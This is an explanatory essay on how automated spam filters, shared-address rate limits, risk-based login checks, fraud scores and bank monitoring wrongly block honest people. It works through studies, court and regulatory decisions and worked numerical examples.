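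The best-known independent measurement covers American campaign mail. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. The team left 22 accounts on each service untouched to see how the filters sorted mail without user input.

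In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 per cent of Republican mail to spam and 8.2 per cent of Democratic mail. The other two services, Outlook and Yahoo, filtered a larger share of Democratic mail. Outlook's rates were 95.8 per cent for Democratic mail and 75.4 per cent for Republican mail, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail. The accounts had subscribed to every list, so a real person with the same subscriptions would have missed a great deal of mail from both parties.

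The researchers then tested whether differences between the messages explained the gap. They paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in features such as length, links and images, and separately compared emails on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. They concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play a role. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because the pairs did not match senders on their reputation or history of complaints. Two emails with nearly identical text can deserve different treatment if one sender bought its mailing list. The researchers mention that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam, and say they have no reason to believe that the providers created the bias deliberately.

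In the remaining accounts, the team imitated users who train their filters. Reading every message made little difference on any service, but moving messages between folders had a large effect on Gmail:

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail sent to spam | Republican mail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving inbox mail to spam five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After moving spam to the inbox five times | 0% | 5.3% |

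Each kind of training involved only four Gmail accounts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is too large to dismiss. Moving mail out of the spam folder had little effect on Outlook's and Yahoo's filters. Even on Gmail, it helps only people who check the spam folder and know to move wanted mail out of it.

Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, arguing that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. Google replied that the study used a small number of new accounts and did not consider internet addresses, domains or sender authentication. It also quoted one of the study's lead researchers, who had told the Washington Post that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed". Google's criticism of the method is fair. Because of these flaws, the study cannot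 establish why the gap existed, but they do not show that there was no gap. Google holds the records of spam complaints that might explain it.

The FEC voted 6–0 in *MUR #7991* that there was no reason to believe Google had broken the law. Its lawyers had advised in the *First General Counsel's Report* that Google credibly described the filter as politically neutral and commercial in purpose. The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, alleging that Gmail diverted its mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. It lost its appeal in January 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges held that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and that the RNC was not one of them. They also worried that a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful filtering. They did not decide whether the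 filter was biased. The ruling rests on California law and does not address the separate federal exemption for spam filtering.

The dispute also reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, after the New York Post reported in August 2025 that Gmail was flagging links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, FTC chair Ferguson (2025) warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. The letter relied on press reports and complaints and did not open an investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

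Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spam traps, offered a less political explanation, telling Krebs on Security that WinRed's mail hit its traps far more often than mail from ActBlue, the Democratic platform. SURBL, a Dutch blocklist, had similar data and said it did not care about the content of the mail. The number of hits also depends on how much mail each platform sends, but the hits are direct evidence that WinRed's mail was reaching addresses whose owners had never asked for it. Even so, SURBL agreed to remove WinRed from its list, and Google confirmed that it had stopped using SURBL's data in Gmail, according to a New York Post article reproduced by Horton (2025).

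Two American researchers, Ellis and Powell, estimated in July 2026 that the blocking cost Republicans $117 million during two periods of 2025, as reported by Barrabi (2026) in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. Between late June and mid-September, first-time donations through WinRed fell 75 per cent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The $117 million corresponds to 142,126 missing first-time donations, about $820 each, so it depends heavily on what the researchers assumed a new donor was worth. A loss across all three providers fits a shared cause, such as a blocklist, better than it fits partisanship at Google.

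In September 2026, Google opened a programme for verified political senders, similar to a pilot it ended in January 2023. Campaigns must pass identity checks and keep spam reports to no more than 0.3 per cent of their mail over 14 days, according to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026). "Bypass" may be too strong a word, since *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), a guide from a company that sends campaign email, says that the filters still apply and that the programme doesn't guarantee a place in the inbox. Critics still expect more unwanted mail. One Democratic strategist called the programme a "VIP lane for campaigns" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

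### When one address stands for thousands of people

Websites also use internet addresses to recognise attackers. If an address sends too many requests or has a bad record, a site may block it, slow it down, or ask anyone using it to prove that they are human. This works well when each address belongs to one household, but many do not.

IPv4, the older and still common system of internet addresses, allows only about 4.3 billion of them. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago, and the regional registries had used up their free supply by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address. These customers have no choice about it and generally don't know about it, whereas people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic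 through a shared relay, usually know that they do.

If 1,000 people share an internet address and a website blocks it because one of them attacked the site, the block also shuts out 999 innocent people. The British telecoms regulator Ofcom warned in 2015 that blocking a shared address as a source of spam email could affect an internet provider's entire subscriber base.

Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attacks, measured part of this problem in 2025. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained a model to recognise shared addresses from their traffic, using more than 200,000 known CGNAT addresses, 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies, and almost 900,000 ordinary ones. The model classified 98 per cent of test cases correctly. The researchers then compared how Cloudflare and its customers treated CGNAT addresses with how they treated others.

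Cloudflare's bot scores, which estimate whether a request comes from an automated program, showed no sign of a penalty for CGNAT addresses. The system labelled 4.8 per cent of requests as bots at the median CGNAT address and 4.7 per cent at the median address without CGNAT. The averages were 7 and 13.1 per cent respectively, so CGNAT traffic was, if anything, less automated. Yet CGNAT addresses hit rate limits, which cap the number of requests a site accepts from one address, three times as often as others.

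The likely reason is that sites count together the requests from everyone who shares an address. Suppose a site accepts 100 requests a minute from each address. A household that makes 20 stays under the limit. But if 50 customers of a mobile network share an address and make five requests each, the site counts 250 and starts refusing requests, although no customer did anything unusual. The customers may see an error page, but they can't tell that other people's requests caused it.

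The burden varies by region. Africa and South Asia have the most users per address, and African providers both use CGNAT more and put more customers behind each address. The threefold difference compares types of address worldwide, so it doesn't measure how much more often African users are blocked. It also counts addresses rather than people, and a single limit on a shared address can affect hundreds of people.

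Website operators can set higher request limits for addresses that serve many people, or count requests by account or browser session where possible. They can't exempt shared addresses entirely, because attackers would then hide behind them. Cloudflare says it is using its model to improve its products and working with customers on their settings. The newer IPv6 system has enough addresses to make this kind of sharing unnecessary, but its adoption has been slow, and more providers have turned to CGNAT.

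## Account lockouts and suspensions

An unfamiliar internet address can also count against people logging in to their own accounts. An *account lockout* is a block the operator places on a person's access to their own account to stop suspected hijacking or abuse. Many lockouts end as soon as the owner enters a code from a phone. A suspension, in which the operator disables the whole account, can take away the owner's email, photos and income.

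### How a login gets its score

Thieves steal passwords in bulk and try them on one website after another, so a correct password is weak evidence that the account's owner is logging in. Many services run a further check after the user enters the correct password. Researchers call this risk-based authentication. The service compares the device, browser, internet address, network, location and time of the login with the account's history. It then lets the user in, asks for more proof (a *challenge*) or blocks the login. Google (2017), for example, said it monitored every login and asked for more information when the device was new or the location unusual.

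Companies generally keep their formulas secret. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using logins to LinkedIn, the professional network where Freeman and Jain worked. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, later tested the score in this form:

score = [p(x₁) ÷ p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) ÷ p(x₂ | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) ÷ p(user | genuine)]

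Each x is a feature of the login, such as its network or browser. p(x₁) is the share of all users' logins that have feature x₁, and p(x₁ | user) is the share of this user's past logins that have it. In the last bracket, p(user | attack) is the chance that an attack targets this user, and p(user | genuine) is this user's share of all genuine logins. A higher score means the login is more suspicious.

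Suppose a woman makes 80 per cent of her logins from a home network that carries 1 per cent of all users' logins, and 90 per cent with a browser that accounts for 10 per cent of them. Dividing the overall share by hers gives 0.0125 for the network and 0.11 for the browser, which multiply to about 0.0014. Then she travels with a new laptop. She has never used the hotel's network or the laptop's browser, so the service has to assume small probabilities for them, say 0.1 and 2 per cent. If they are as common among other users as her old ones, the ratios become 10 and 5, and their product is 50, about 36,000 times higher. Multiplying the ratios treats the new network and the new browser as independent warnings, although both result from the same trip.

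The last bracket puts people who seldom log in at a disadvantage by raising their scores. In a service with 100,000 genuine logins and 1,000 users who are all equally likely to be attacked, a user with 500 logins gets a factor of 0.2, while a user with 5 gets a factor of 20. The second user's score is therefore 100 times higher for an otherwise identical login.

Freeman and Jain's team ranked logins in data from 2015 by how suspicious they looked, using only the internet address and browser. The most suspicious 10 per cent included 89 per cent of known account takeovers. A simpler rule that flags any login from a new country would have stopped 99 per cent of one botnet attack. But it would have stopped only 7 per cent of the takeovers that had got past LinkedIn's defences, which already took the country into account, and it would have flagged nearly 4 per cent of genuine logins. The team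 called the acceptable false positive rate "entirely a business decision" and chose 10 per cent as an arbitrary baseline.

Flagging 10 per cent of logins would be intolerable if every flag meant a block. Wiefling and colleagues studied data from the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor, whose security team identified 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins. Blocking a tenth of those logins would have stopped more than 14,000 for every takeover the team found. Such a rate is bearable if a flag leads to a challenge instead, provided that the account's owner can complete it.

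### How often real users are stopped

Telenor's data cover 3.3 million users between February 2020 and February 2021. The researchers replayed the genuine logins to see which ones the score would have challenged at different levels of security. To stop 99 per cent of simulated attackers who imitated the victim's country, and in some cases the victim's device, the system had to challenge a typical daily user at every fourth login. People who logged in weekly or less often faced a challenge almost every time. The researchers expected them to tolerate this because it would happen only about once a month, but warned that some would be unable to respond after so long. They recommended a less strict setting for services that people rarely use.

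*What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a website with 780 users, found far fewer interruptions. Most genuine users never faced a challenge, even at settings that blocked attackers in the victim's own country. The website's users logged in about 12 times on average, compared with fewer than 4 at Telenor, so the system had more login history for each user.

Neither study shows whether people could complete the challenges. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured this at Google, where most of them worked, in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They used 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users and over 350,000 hijacking attempts from 2017 and 2018. The table compares several challenges. Its first column covers low-risk logins from new devices and networks, which may include a few by hijackers.

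| Challenge | Users who passed | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on a phone | 38% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 62% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 5% | 92% | too few cases |
| Recall the registered phone number | 65% | 26% | 50% |
| Recall the last login location | 77% | 10% | too few cases |

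Thieves can also answer the questions that owners find easiest, often because the victim has typed the answer into a fake page. Phone challenges stop far more thieves, but they also block people who don't have their phone with them. Google (2019) reported an experiment in which 38 per cent of users did not have access to their phone when challenged, and gave the risk of lockout as a reason for not challenging every login.

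Overall, 52 per cent of legitimate users failed to sign in when they met a challenge, but more than 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short period. The first figure probably overstates the difficulty, because one of the four groups in the study could press "Skip" after five seconds and continue. People who faced only a password were slightly less likely to get in, so some of the challenged users who never got in may have lost interest. Still, up to 27,000 of every million people challenged did not get in during that period, and the data don't show how many of them gave up and how many were locked out.

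More recent figures come from the University of California, Irvine, where students and staff must approve logins to a computer cluster through Duo, a phone app. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed logs of about 2,560 users from August 2024 to April 2025. Of all authentications, 4.35 per cent failed because the Duo step was not completed. Of 57 people who answered a survey, 25 had experienced a failed Duo login. Almost all the users were students, most of them in computing, and they expected the prompt every time, so a surprise challenge would probably cause more failures among the general public.

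A challenge that often fails may also lead an operator to refuse people outright. Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, compare the expected cost of accepting, refusing and challenging a login. If p is the probability that the user is an impostor and r the probability that a challenge settles the matter correctly, then:

- cost of accepting = p × fraud loss
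- cost of refusing = (1 − p) × cost of refusing a genuine customer
- cost of challenging = cost of the challenge + (1 − r) × (cost of accepting + cost of refusing)

A bank might face a login with a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Fraud would cost the bank $500, refusing a genuine customer would cost it $20, and a challenge would cost $1. On average, accepting the login costs $50 and refusing it costs $18. A challenge that works 90 per cent of the time costs $7.80 on average, so the bank should use it. If the challenge works only half the time, that average rises to $35, and the bank's cheapest option is to refuse the login, even though the customer is 90 per cent likely to be genuine. The $20 covers the bank's lost business but not the customer's own loss. The model is theoretical, and Khadka and Das acknowledge that banks may struggle to estimate these costs.

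### Locking out somebody else

An older defence locks an account after a set number of wrong passwords. This stops a thief from guessing indefinitely, but it also lets anyone who knows the username, which is often an email address, lock the owner out. If a service locks an account for half an hour after ten wrong passwords, a script that sends ten every half hour can keep the owner out almost continuously.

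Mass password guessing can have the same effect, even without malice towards the owner. Telenor's service recorded 18.8 million failed logins, more than the successful ones, and a quarter of the failures used a real username. Many were probably typing errors, but the researchers identified about 2.3 million attacks.

An operator can count failed logins by internet address instead of by account, but an attacker with thousands of addresses will stay under the limit, and people who share an address may use up one another's attempts. The operator can also allow extra attempts from a device that the account's owner has logged in from before, although this does not help an owner with a new phone.

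Risk-based login largely avoids the problem when it scores only attempts with the right password, as LinkedIn's model did. A stranger can still affect the score if the operator uses failed logins to estimate p(user | attack), the probability that an attack targets a given user, because each wrong guess then makes the real owner look riskier. Wiefling and colleagues tested this method and advised services to use such attack data with caution or not at all.

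### Recovery without a phone

People who have lost their phone, their number and their password have few ways left to prove that they own an account. When Google's system in the 2019 study flagged a login as suspicious, it chose the strongest challenge that the owner should have been able to complete. An account with a working phone got only phone challenges, and failing one did not lead to an easier question. This prevented a thief from claiming to have lost the phone and then answering a question with stolen information. But it could also lock out a genuine owner until they got back to a device or network that Google recognised.

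Google accepted some weaker proofs in a separate recovery process and could ask for several in a row, but people often failed those too. Even on familiar devices or networks, users passed 42 per cent of the text message challenges in recovery, 22 per cent of the security questions and 13 per cent of the questions about when they had created the account. A person could fail one challenge and pass another, so these figures do not measure how many people permanently lost their accounts.

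*SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (2024), a review of research, argues that designers of backup login methods should assume the user has lost their device, because that is the main reason people need a backup. A second device that is already logged in can help, but many people use a service on only one. Changing phones or numbers can cause trouble even when the old phone isn't lost, as some of the Duo users in Irvine reported.

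Easier account recovery would help some thieves as well as owners. About four in five consumers worldwide worry about losing all their online accounts to a hack, according to a study by Google and the polling company Morning Consult.

### The Google suspension of November 2026

On Saturday 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. Antigravity, Google's app for writing software with AI agents, had asked him for an identity check before he could use its models, and he said he was banned while trying to complete it, as Sharma reported. Google's notice suggested that a bot might have created the account, or that somebody had used it alongside several others to break the rules. Dunnagan had created it himself a few years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully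 banned* (2026). It was a secondary account, so he lost less than he might have.

Many developers took the post as proof that they could lose their email for using Google's AI tools. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind promised publicly to fix the problem, and Dunnagan had his account back within a day. On 30 November, Google said the suspension "was a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI usage. It said its automated systems look for signs of hijacking or abuse and in rare cases flag harmless accounts.

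According to Faisal, Dunnagan thought that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off Google's fraud detection. This is plausible. The published formula gives higher scores to people who rarely log in, and Freeman and Jain's team remarked that one could argue for treating every login after a long dormant period as suspicious. Google's system is secret, so the resemblance doesn't establish the cause.

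Owners have to prove different things depending on what Google suspects. If Google suspects that a thief has taken over an account, the owner is a victim who should get it back after proving who they are. If it suspects that a bot created the account, it has no reason to think there is an owner. The notice to Dunnagan suggested that a bot had created the account, while Google's later statement mentioned both hijacking and abuse.

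An account may become eligible for deletion after it has been disabled for a year. Google said it had deleted none of Dunnagan's data. According to TechSpot, other users claimed on X that their files and emails were missing when they regained their accounts, but such posts are hard to verify.

Google responded by expanding text message checks so that more people could lift a suspension themselves. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would stop lengthy lockouts caused by false positives, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Google had previously been phasing out text messages as a second step in ordinary logins, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Google is (and isn’t) planning with SMS account verification*. The two policies are compatible because text messages are weaker than phone prompts against a determined thief but work well against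 bots, which failed every text message challenge in the 2019 study.

The expansion should help owners who still have their phone and number, but it offers little to those who have lost them. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain services* warns that some verification options are unavailable for certain accounts, devices and regions. The page also describes a milder approach to suspected bots, in which people who do not verify can keep using their accounts, but not the services that bots are likely to abuse. As Sharma pointed out, Dunnagan also had an unusual advantage because his post went viral and somebody at Google DeepMind answered it. Most people have only the appeal form.

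### How one block spreads

Ed Andersen's complaint about a frozen payments account appeared the same weekend, and commentators soon merged the two stories. Andersen reported that the freeze stopped AdSense, the service that pays him for advertising, and that the loss of AdSense then suspended his channel from the programme through which YouTube shares revenue. He did not report losing his whole Google account. The evidence for this sequence is his own description, but it shows how a block on one service can lead to blocks on others. Each step may follow a sensible rule, since an advertising service cannot pay into a frozen account, but the channel can lose its income without anyone deciding that it did something wrong.

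Linking services also raises the risk that a user wrongly loses an account. Suppose five services each wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless users a year, independently of one another. If each service acts alone, a harmless user has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing any particular account. If a flag on one service closes all five accounts together, that chance rises to about 0.5 per cent.

Losing an email account can also lock people out of accounts at other companies, because they use it to reset those passwords. *SoK* describes such a master account as a single point of failure. It also notes that people often set up chains or loops, in which one account is used to recover another, and underestimate how much their accounts depend on each other. One woman said it "felt as if her house had burned down" when Google closed her account after wrongly flagging it for inappropriate material.

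The best argument for blocking an entire account is that hijacking can spread through the same links to other accounts. A thief who can read somebody's email can reset their other passwords, so leaving the inbox open during a suspected hijacking could be disastrous. That argument is much weaker when the only suspicious event is a payment. Andersen wanted Google to block individual services instead of entire accounts, and Google says it already does this when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity. It normally warns the user first, then disables only the service they misused.

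Businesses that depend on one company for customers face a similar risk. Google admits in *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* that it sometimes suspends legitimate advertisers, and says it has improved its detection and appeals. According to PPC Land's *Google tightens phone number policy to combat fraud in ads*, Google reported in November 2025 that incorrect suspensions had fallen by more than 80 per cent, though readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many remain.

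### Adults who have to prove their age

Companies such as Discord, a chat service, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use age-prediction systems to identify likely minors. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor faces restrictions until they prove their age. This is usually milder than a lockout because the person keeps the account.

Minors are much more common than hijackers, so a larger share of the flags should be right, but the system can still flag many adults by mistake. If a service had 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its system flagged 90 per cent of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults, it would restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults.

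The operator may also have good reason to set a low threshold. If it judges that exposing a minor to harm is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, then under the threshold rule it should restrict anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a minor. About nine in ten of the people just above that threshold would be adults.

Some of those adults will refuse to show an identity document or their face, and others will have no suitable document. Counting only the people who prove their age would therefore understate the system's errors.

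## Fraud scores, bank account closures and shared watchlists

Proving their identity often gets people back into a locked email account, but it does little to help a customer whose bank suspects them of fraud or money laundering, because the bank already knows who they are. The bank may also share its suspicion with other firms, which may then refuse to serve the person for years without examining the original evidence.

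### The moment before a card payment

When somebody pays by card online, the request usually travels from the shop through a payment processor and a card network to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. Fraud software can score the request at several points on the way. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework* (2026) sets out a typical sequence for online bank payments. The software turns each request into a set of features and scores it before any money moves. It then only has to compare the score with a threshold that the developers chose while testing the model.

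*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), for example, describes a fraud model with 14 features, using 200,000 simulated card payments that imitate a bank's records. The features include the seconds since the customer's last purchase, the number of purchases in the past hour, spending over 24 hours, the age of the account, and whether the card's security code matched. None of these shows why someone is making a purchase. A thief and a person furnishing a new flat with a new card may both make five large purchases in an hour.

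The model also uses the merchant's past fraud rate, which it smooths so that a few payments do not distort it. A common way to do this is to add some imaginary average payments to each shop's record:

smoothed rate = (frauds at the shop + m × average rate) ÷ (payments at the shop + m)

If m is 100 and the average rate is 1.83 per cent, as in the invented data, a new shop with one fraud in two payments gets a rate of 2.8 per cent instead of 50 per cent. A shop with 500 frauds in 5,000 payments gets 9.8 per cent, because its 5,000 real payments outweigh the 100 imaginary ones. Honest customers of that shop then start with a higher risk score because of other people's fraud, much like people who share an internet address with an attacker.

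Location can matter more than anything the buyer does. Ali (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, made card payments on two websites while varying the device data, the amount and the region. The payments went through 3-D Secure 2.0, a protocol that checks the identity of people who pay by card online. The approximate shares of payments declined were:

| | Usual device and amount | Device or amount changed |
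|---|---|---|
| Card's home region | Under 5% | 40% |
| Foreign region | 60% | Nearly all |

The odds of the card being blocked were also three times as high in a foreign region. This was a small experiment from 2020, so the percentages may not describe today's systems, but the pattern makes sense from the issuer's side. Cross-border payments accounted for 63 per cent of the value of card fraud in 2021, according to the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023). However, an honest tourist using a borrowed laptop still falls into the group with the worst results in the table.

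Operators can get more out of weak signals by looking at where the money goes. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, describe a method from Grab, a company that runs a ride-hailing and payments app in Southeast Asia. One cheap signal had a precision of only 16 per cent when they used it alone to find people abusing promotions. Signals of this kind include a jailbroken phone, whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions, and several accounts on one device, which is also common in families. The researchers therefore looked for merchants with far too many customers who showed the signal. The usual measure of "far too many" is a z-score:

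z = (x − n × p) ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of customers at the merchant, p is the share of all users who show the signal, and x is the number who show it at this merchant. If p is 2 per cent and the merchant has 1,000 customers, about 20 should show the signal. A count of 64 gives a z-score of roughly 10, the threshold He and Loh used in their first test, where precision rose above 91 per cent. In this example, though, about 20 of the 64 customers would show the signal by coincidence, so an operator that blocked all 64 would still block innocent people.

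### Who refused the payment

The issuer, the processor and the shop can each set a fraud-score threshold. According to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), Mastercard's Decision Intelligence gives issuers and merchants a composite score to act on, while PayPal's system blocks high-risk payments itself and sends merely suspicious ones to a human reviewer. A shop can add its own rules on top of a processor's score.

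The shopper usually gets one vague message, such as Stripe's generic decline, whether the shop, the payment processor or the card-issuing bank refused the payment. The shopper may then call the bank about a payment that never reached it, or argue with a shop that has no power over the bank. If each of the three companies wrongly refused 1 in 1,000 honest payments, independently of the others, nearly 3 in 1,000 would fail, though each company could truthfully report a rate of 0.1 per cent.

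Even when the bank itself declined the payment, the customer often has to contact it first. An industry report covered by the trade publication Digital Transactions found that card issuers had failed to contact 90 per cent of cardholders whose payments were wrongly declined. Just over half of the cardholders called customer service, and 38 per cent went to a branch. The article is undated and the figures may be old, since many banks now text customers to let them confirm a payment. Those customers can clear up the mistake in seconds, but only if the bank was the one that declined the payment.

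An issuer has weak financial reasons to reduce its mistakes. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), an academic study of card fraud, assumes that half of wrongly declined sales go through later on the same card, and that the issuer loses a fee of 1.75 per cent on the rest. On those assumptions, wrongly declining a €100 purchase costs the issuer about €0.88 on average, whereas approving a fraudulent one costs the full €100, which it has to refund. Under the threshold rule explained earlier, the issuer should block any payment with a probability of fraud above

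0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 100) = 0.9 per cent

More than 99 in 100 of the payments just above that threshold would be honest. The calculation leaves out the cost of losing customers who get annoyed and switch to another card. That cost is probably the main reason issuers are less strict than this. But customers also leave after a fraud. In the report that Digital Transactions covered, half of fraud victims used the card less and 45 per cent stopped using it.

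Banks lose little directly when they wrongly decline payments. *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026), a sales pitch from the payment technology vendor BPC, estimates that the average issuer loses $160,000 a year in fees this way. At a fee of 1.75 per cent, that corresponds to about $9 million in attempted purchases. Shops and shoppers bear most of the loss when those purchases fail.

### Counting the honest buyers

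European authorities publish detailed statistics on payment fraud. The ECB put card fraud at 0.028 per cent of the value of payments in 2021, or €28 in every €100,000. A later joint report by the ECB and the European Banking Authority covers cards, transfers, direct debits and other payments from 2022 to 2024. No central bank seems to publish comparable statistics on payments that banks wrongly declined.

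The 2017 study is more useful than most sources because it reports precision with the share of fraud caught held at 89 per cent. Better features raised precision from 11.66 to 41 per cent, cutting the number of honest payments flagged for every fraudulent one from about 7.6 to about 1.4. Most flagged payments were still honest, but the change removed four-fifths of the false alarms without letting more fraud through, so at least some wrong declines come from weak models and not from an unavoidable trade-off.

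Other figures come from companies that sell research or fraud tools, and they vary widely. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), a report by the research firm Javelin, estimated that 1 in 15 consumers had a payment wrongly declined in 2017. Stripe gives an error rate of 0.1 per cent per payment for its own blocks. The two figures can be consistent because one person makes many payments. At Stripe's rate, somebody who makes 70 payments a year has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁷⁰, or about 6.8 per cent, of at least one wrong refusal, which is close to 1 in 15.

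*Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, a blog post on the financial news site Finextra, repeats a claim from the payment company Worldpay that American businesses falsely decline 11 per cent of online transactions. A study by PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, and the processor Nuvei also found a rate of 11 per cent, but for all failed payments, including those caused by expired cards, typing errors and empty accounts as well as suspected fraud. If the two figures have the same origin, someone mislabelled ordinary payment failures as false declines. Whatever its origin, the false-decline figure is over a hundred times Stripe's rate and needs stronger evidence than a vendor's blog post.

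Vendors' claims of success are equally hard to use. According to the 2025 review of fraud tools, Mastercard reported 30 per cent fewer false declines among its clients, but without a starting level, readers cannot work out how many remained. PayPal claimed a false positive rate below 5 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a rate just under 5 per cent would mean roughly 50 honest payments flagged for every fraudulent one. Visa reports that false positives kept rising in 2026 even as fraud fell for the second year running. That would fit a shift towards stricter thresholds, though Visa also sells tools to fix the problem.

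### From an alert to a closed account

*Transaction monitoring* is automated screening of payments and accounts for signs of fraud or money laundering. It looks at single payments and at patterns over days or months. Some of it uses fixed rules, such as an alert for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report cash transactions. Models add alerts when an account's activity differs from its own past or from that of similar accounts. Staff then review the alerts, may question the customer, and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report and whether to keep the account open. Filing a report does not oblige the bank to close the account.

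Many of the warning signs banks look for also fit legal behaviour. *Closing the book on account closures* (Trew, 2024), a defence of banks by a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, lists cash-heavy businesses, transfers to certain countries, large round sums, and more money than a customer's stated job would suggest. A restaurant owner who supports relatives abroad might fit several of these. Trew concedes that some official warning signs are vague or also cover innocent activity, and that bankers lack the information available to police and intelligence agencies.

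*Banks are dumping more customers without any warning* (Roberts, 2023) summarises a New York Times investigation from November 2023 into over 500 cases in which American banks abruptly dropped customers. Customers could not pay bills on time, small businesses struggled to pay their staff, and cancelled credit cards could damage credit scores. Banks generally returned customers' money, but sometimes only after weeks. A person who had worked on closures told the newspaper that nobody stopped to see "a single mom running a babysitting business" behind the red flags. Suspicious activity reports had risen by 50 per cent in two years, but the newspaper found no precise data on closures. Because the cases came from people with a grievance, they are evidence of real and varied harm but cannot be used to estimate what share of closures were wrong.

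Trew replied for the banks that involuntary closures are rare and that no bank leaves the decision to "an algorithm without human review". Banks compete for customers and gain nothing by losing a good one. Former customers can also complain to a regulator.

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated decisions, tested a similar claim in Europe with the news agency AFP. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes two people who lost accounts. A bank in France closed the account of an imam's mosque while he was a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The other person, Atilio Andrade, ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His first bank blocked his accounts, and his next bank froze his new ones almost immediately. After months of inquiries, he learned that the second bank had mislabelled his transfers as currency exchange, which banks treat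 as high risk. He spent two years fighting the decisions.

Andrade's first bank denied using artificial intelligence to enforce closures. After the reporters obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect suspicious operations, the bank said that algorithms played a part but that a person always had the final say. AlgorithmWatch concluded that nobody could reliably confirm whether an algorithm had caused either closure. The investigation is therefore good evidence that closure decisions are opaque and that one labelling error occurred, but weak evidence of how often software is responsible for closures.

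The banks' claim about human review is probably true. A compliance chief at La Banque Postale, a French bank, told the reporters that 17,000 to 20,000 people in Paris alone review such alerts. But the value of that review depends on whether reviewers can find out more than the alert shows and whether they can safely dismiss it. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said that bank investigators prefer to "err on the safe side" because they fear blame if a money-laundering case emerges later. Fines for weak controls can run into billions, while wrongly rejecting a customer loses the bank only a little business. Reviewers who face those incentives will make some of the same mistakes as an automated system with a cautious threshold.

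Human judgment can also work against customers, as when managers decide in advance whom they do not want to serve. In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, reported on the nine largest banks it oversees. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and found policies or practices that may have led banks to limit services because of customers' political or religious views or lawful business activities, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). This finding does not establish that the banks limited services for those reasons, but a customer who gets no explanation cannot tell whether such a policy or a false alarm was the cause.

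### The closure a bank cannot explain

American law forbids banks from telling customers anything that could reveal the existence of a suspicious activity report, because suspects who learn they are under scrutiny might move their money, destroy records or warn others. Speed matters because stolen funds sometimes stay in an intermediary's account for no more than 15 minutes, according to *Following the Fraud*, a study by the British security think tank RUSI.

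The ban also affects customers about whom no bank has filed a report. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers would soon work out that no explanation meant a report. The safest course for the bank is therefore to send everyone the same letter with no reasons, including people whose accounts it closed because of a clerical mistake. Wrongly suspected customers then don't know what accusation to answer, and the bank loses its best chance of learning that it was wrong.

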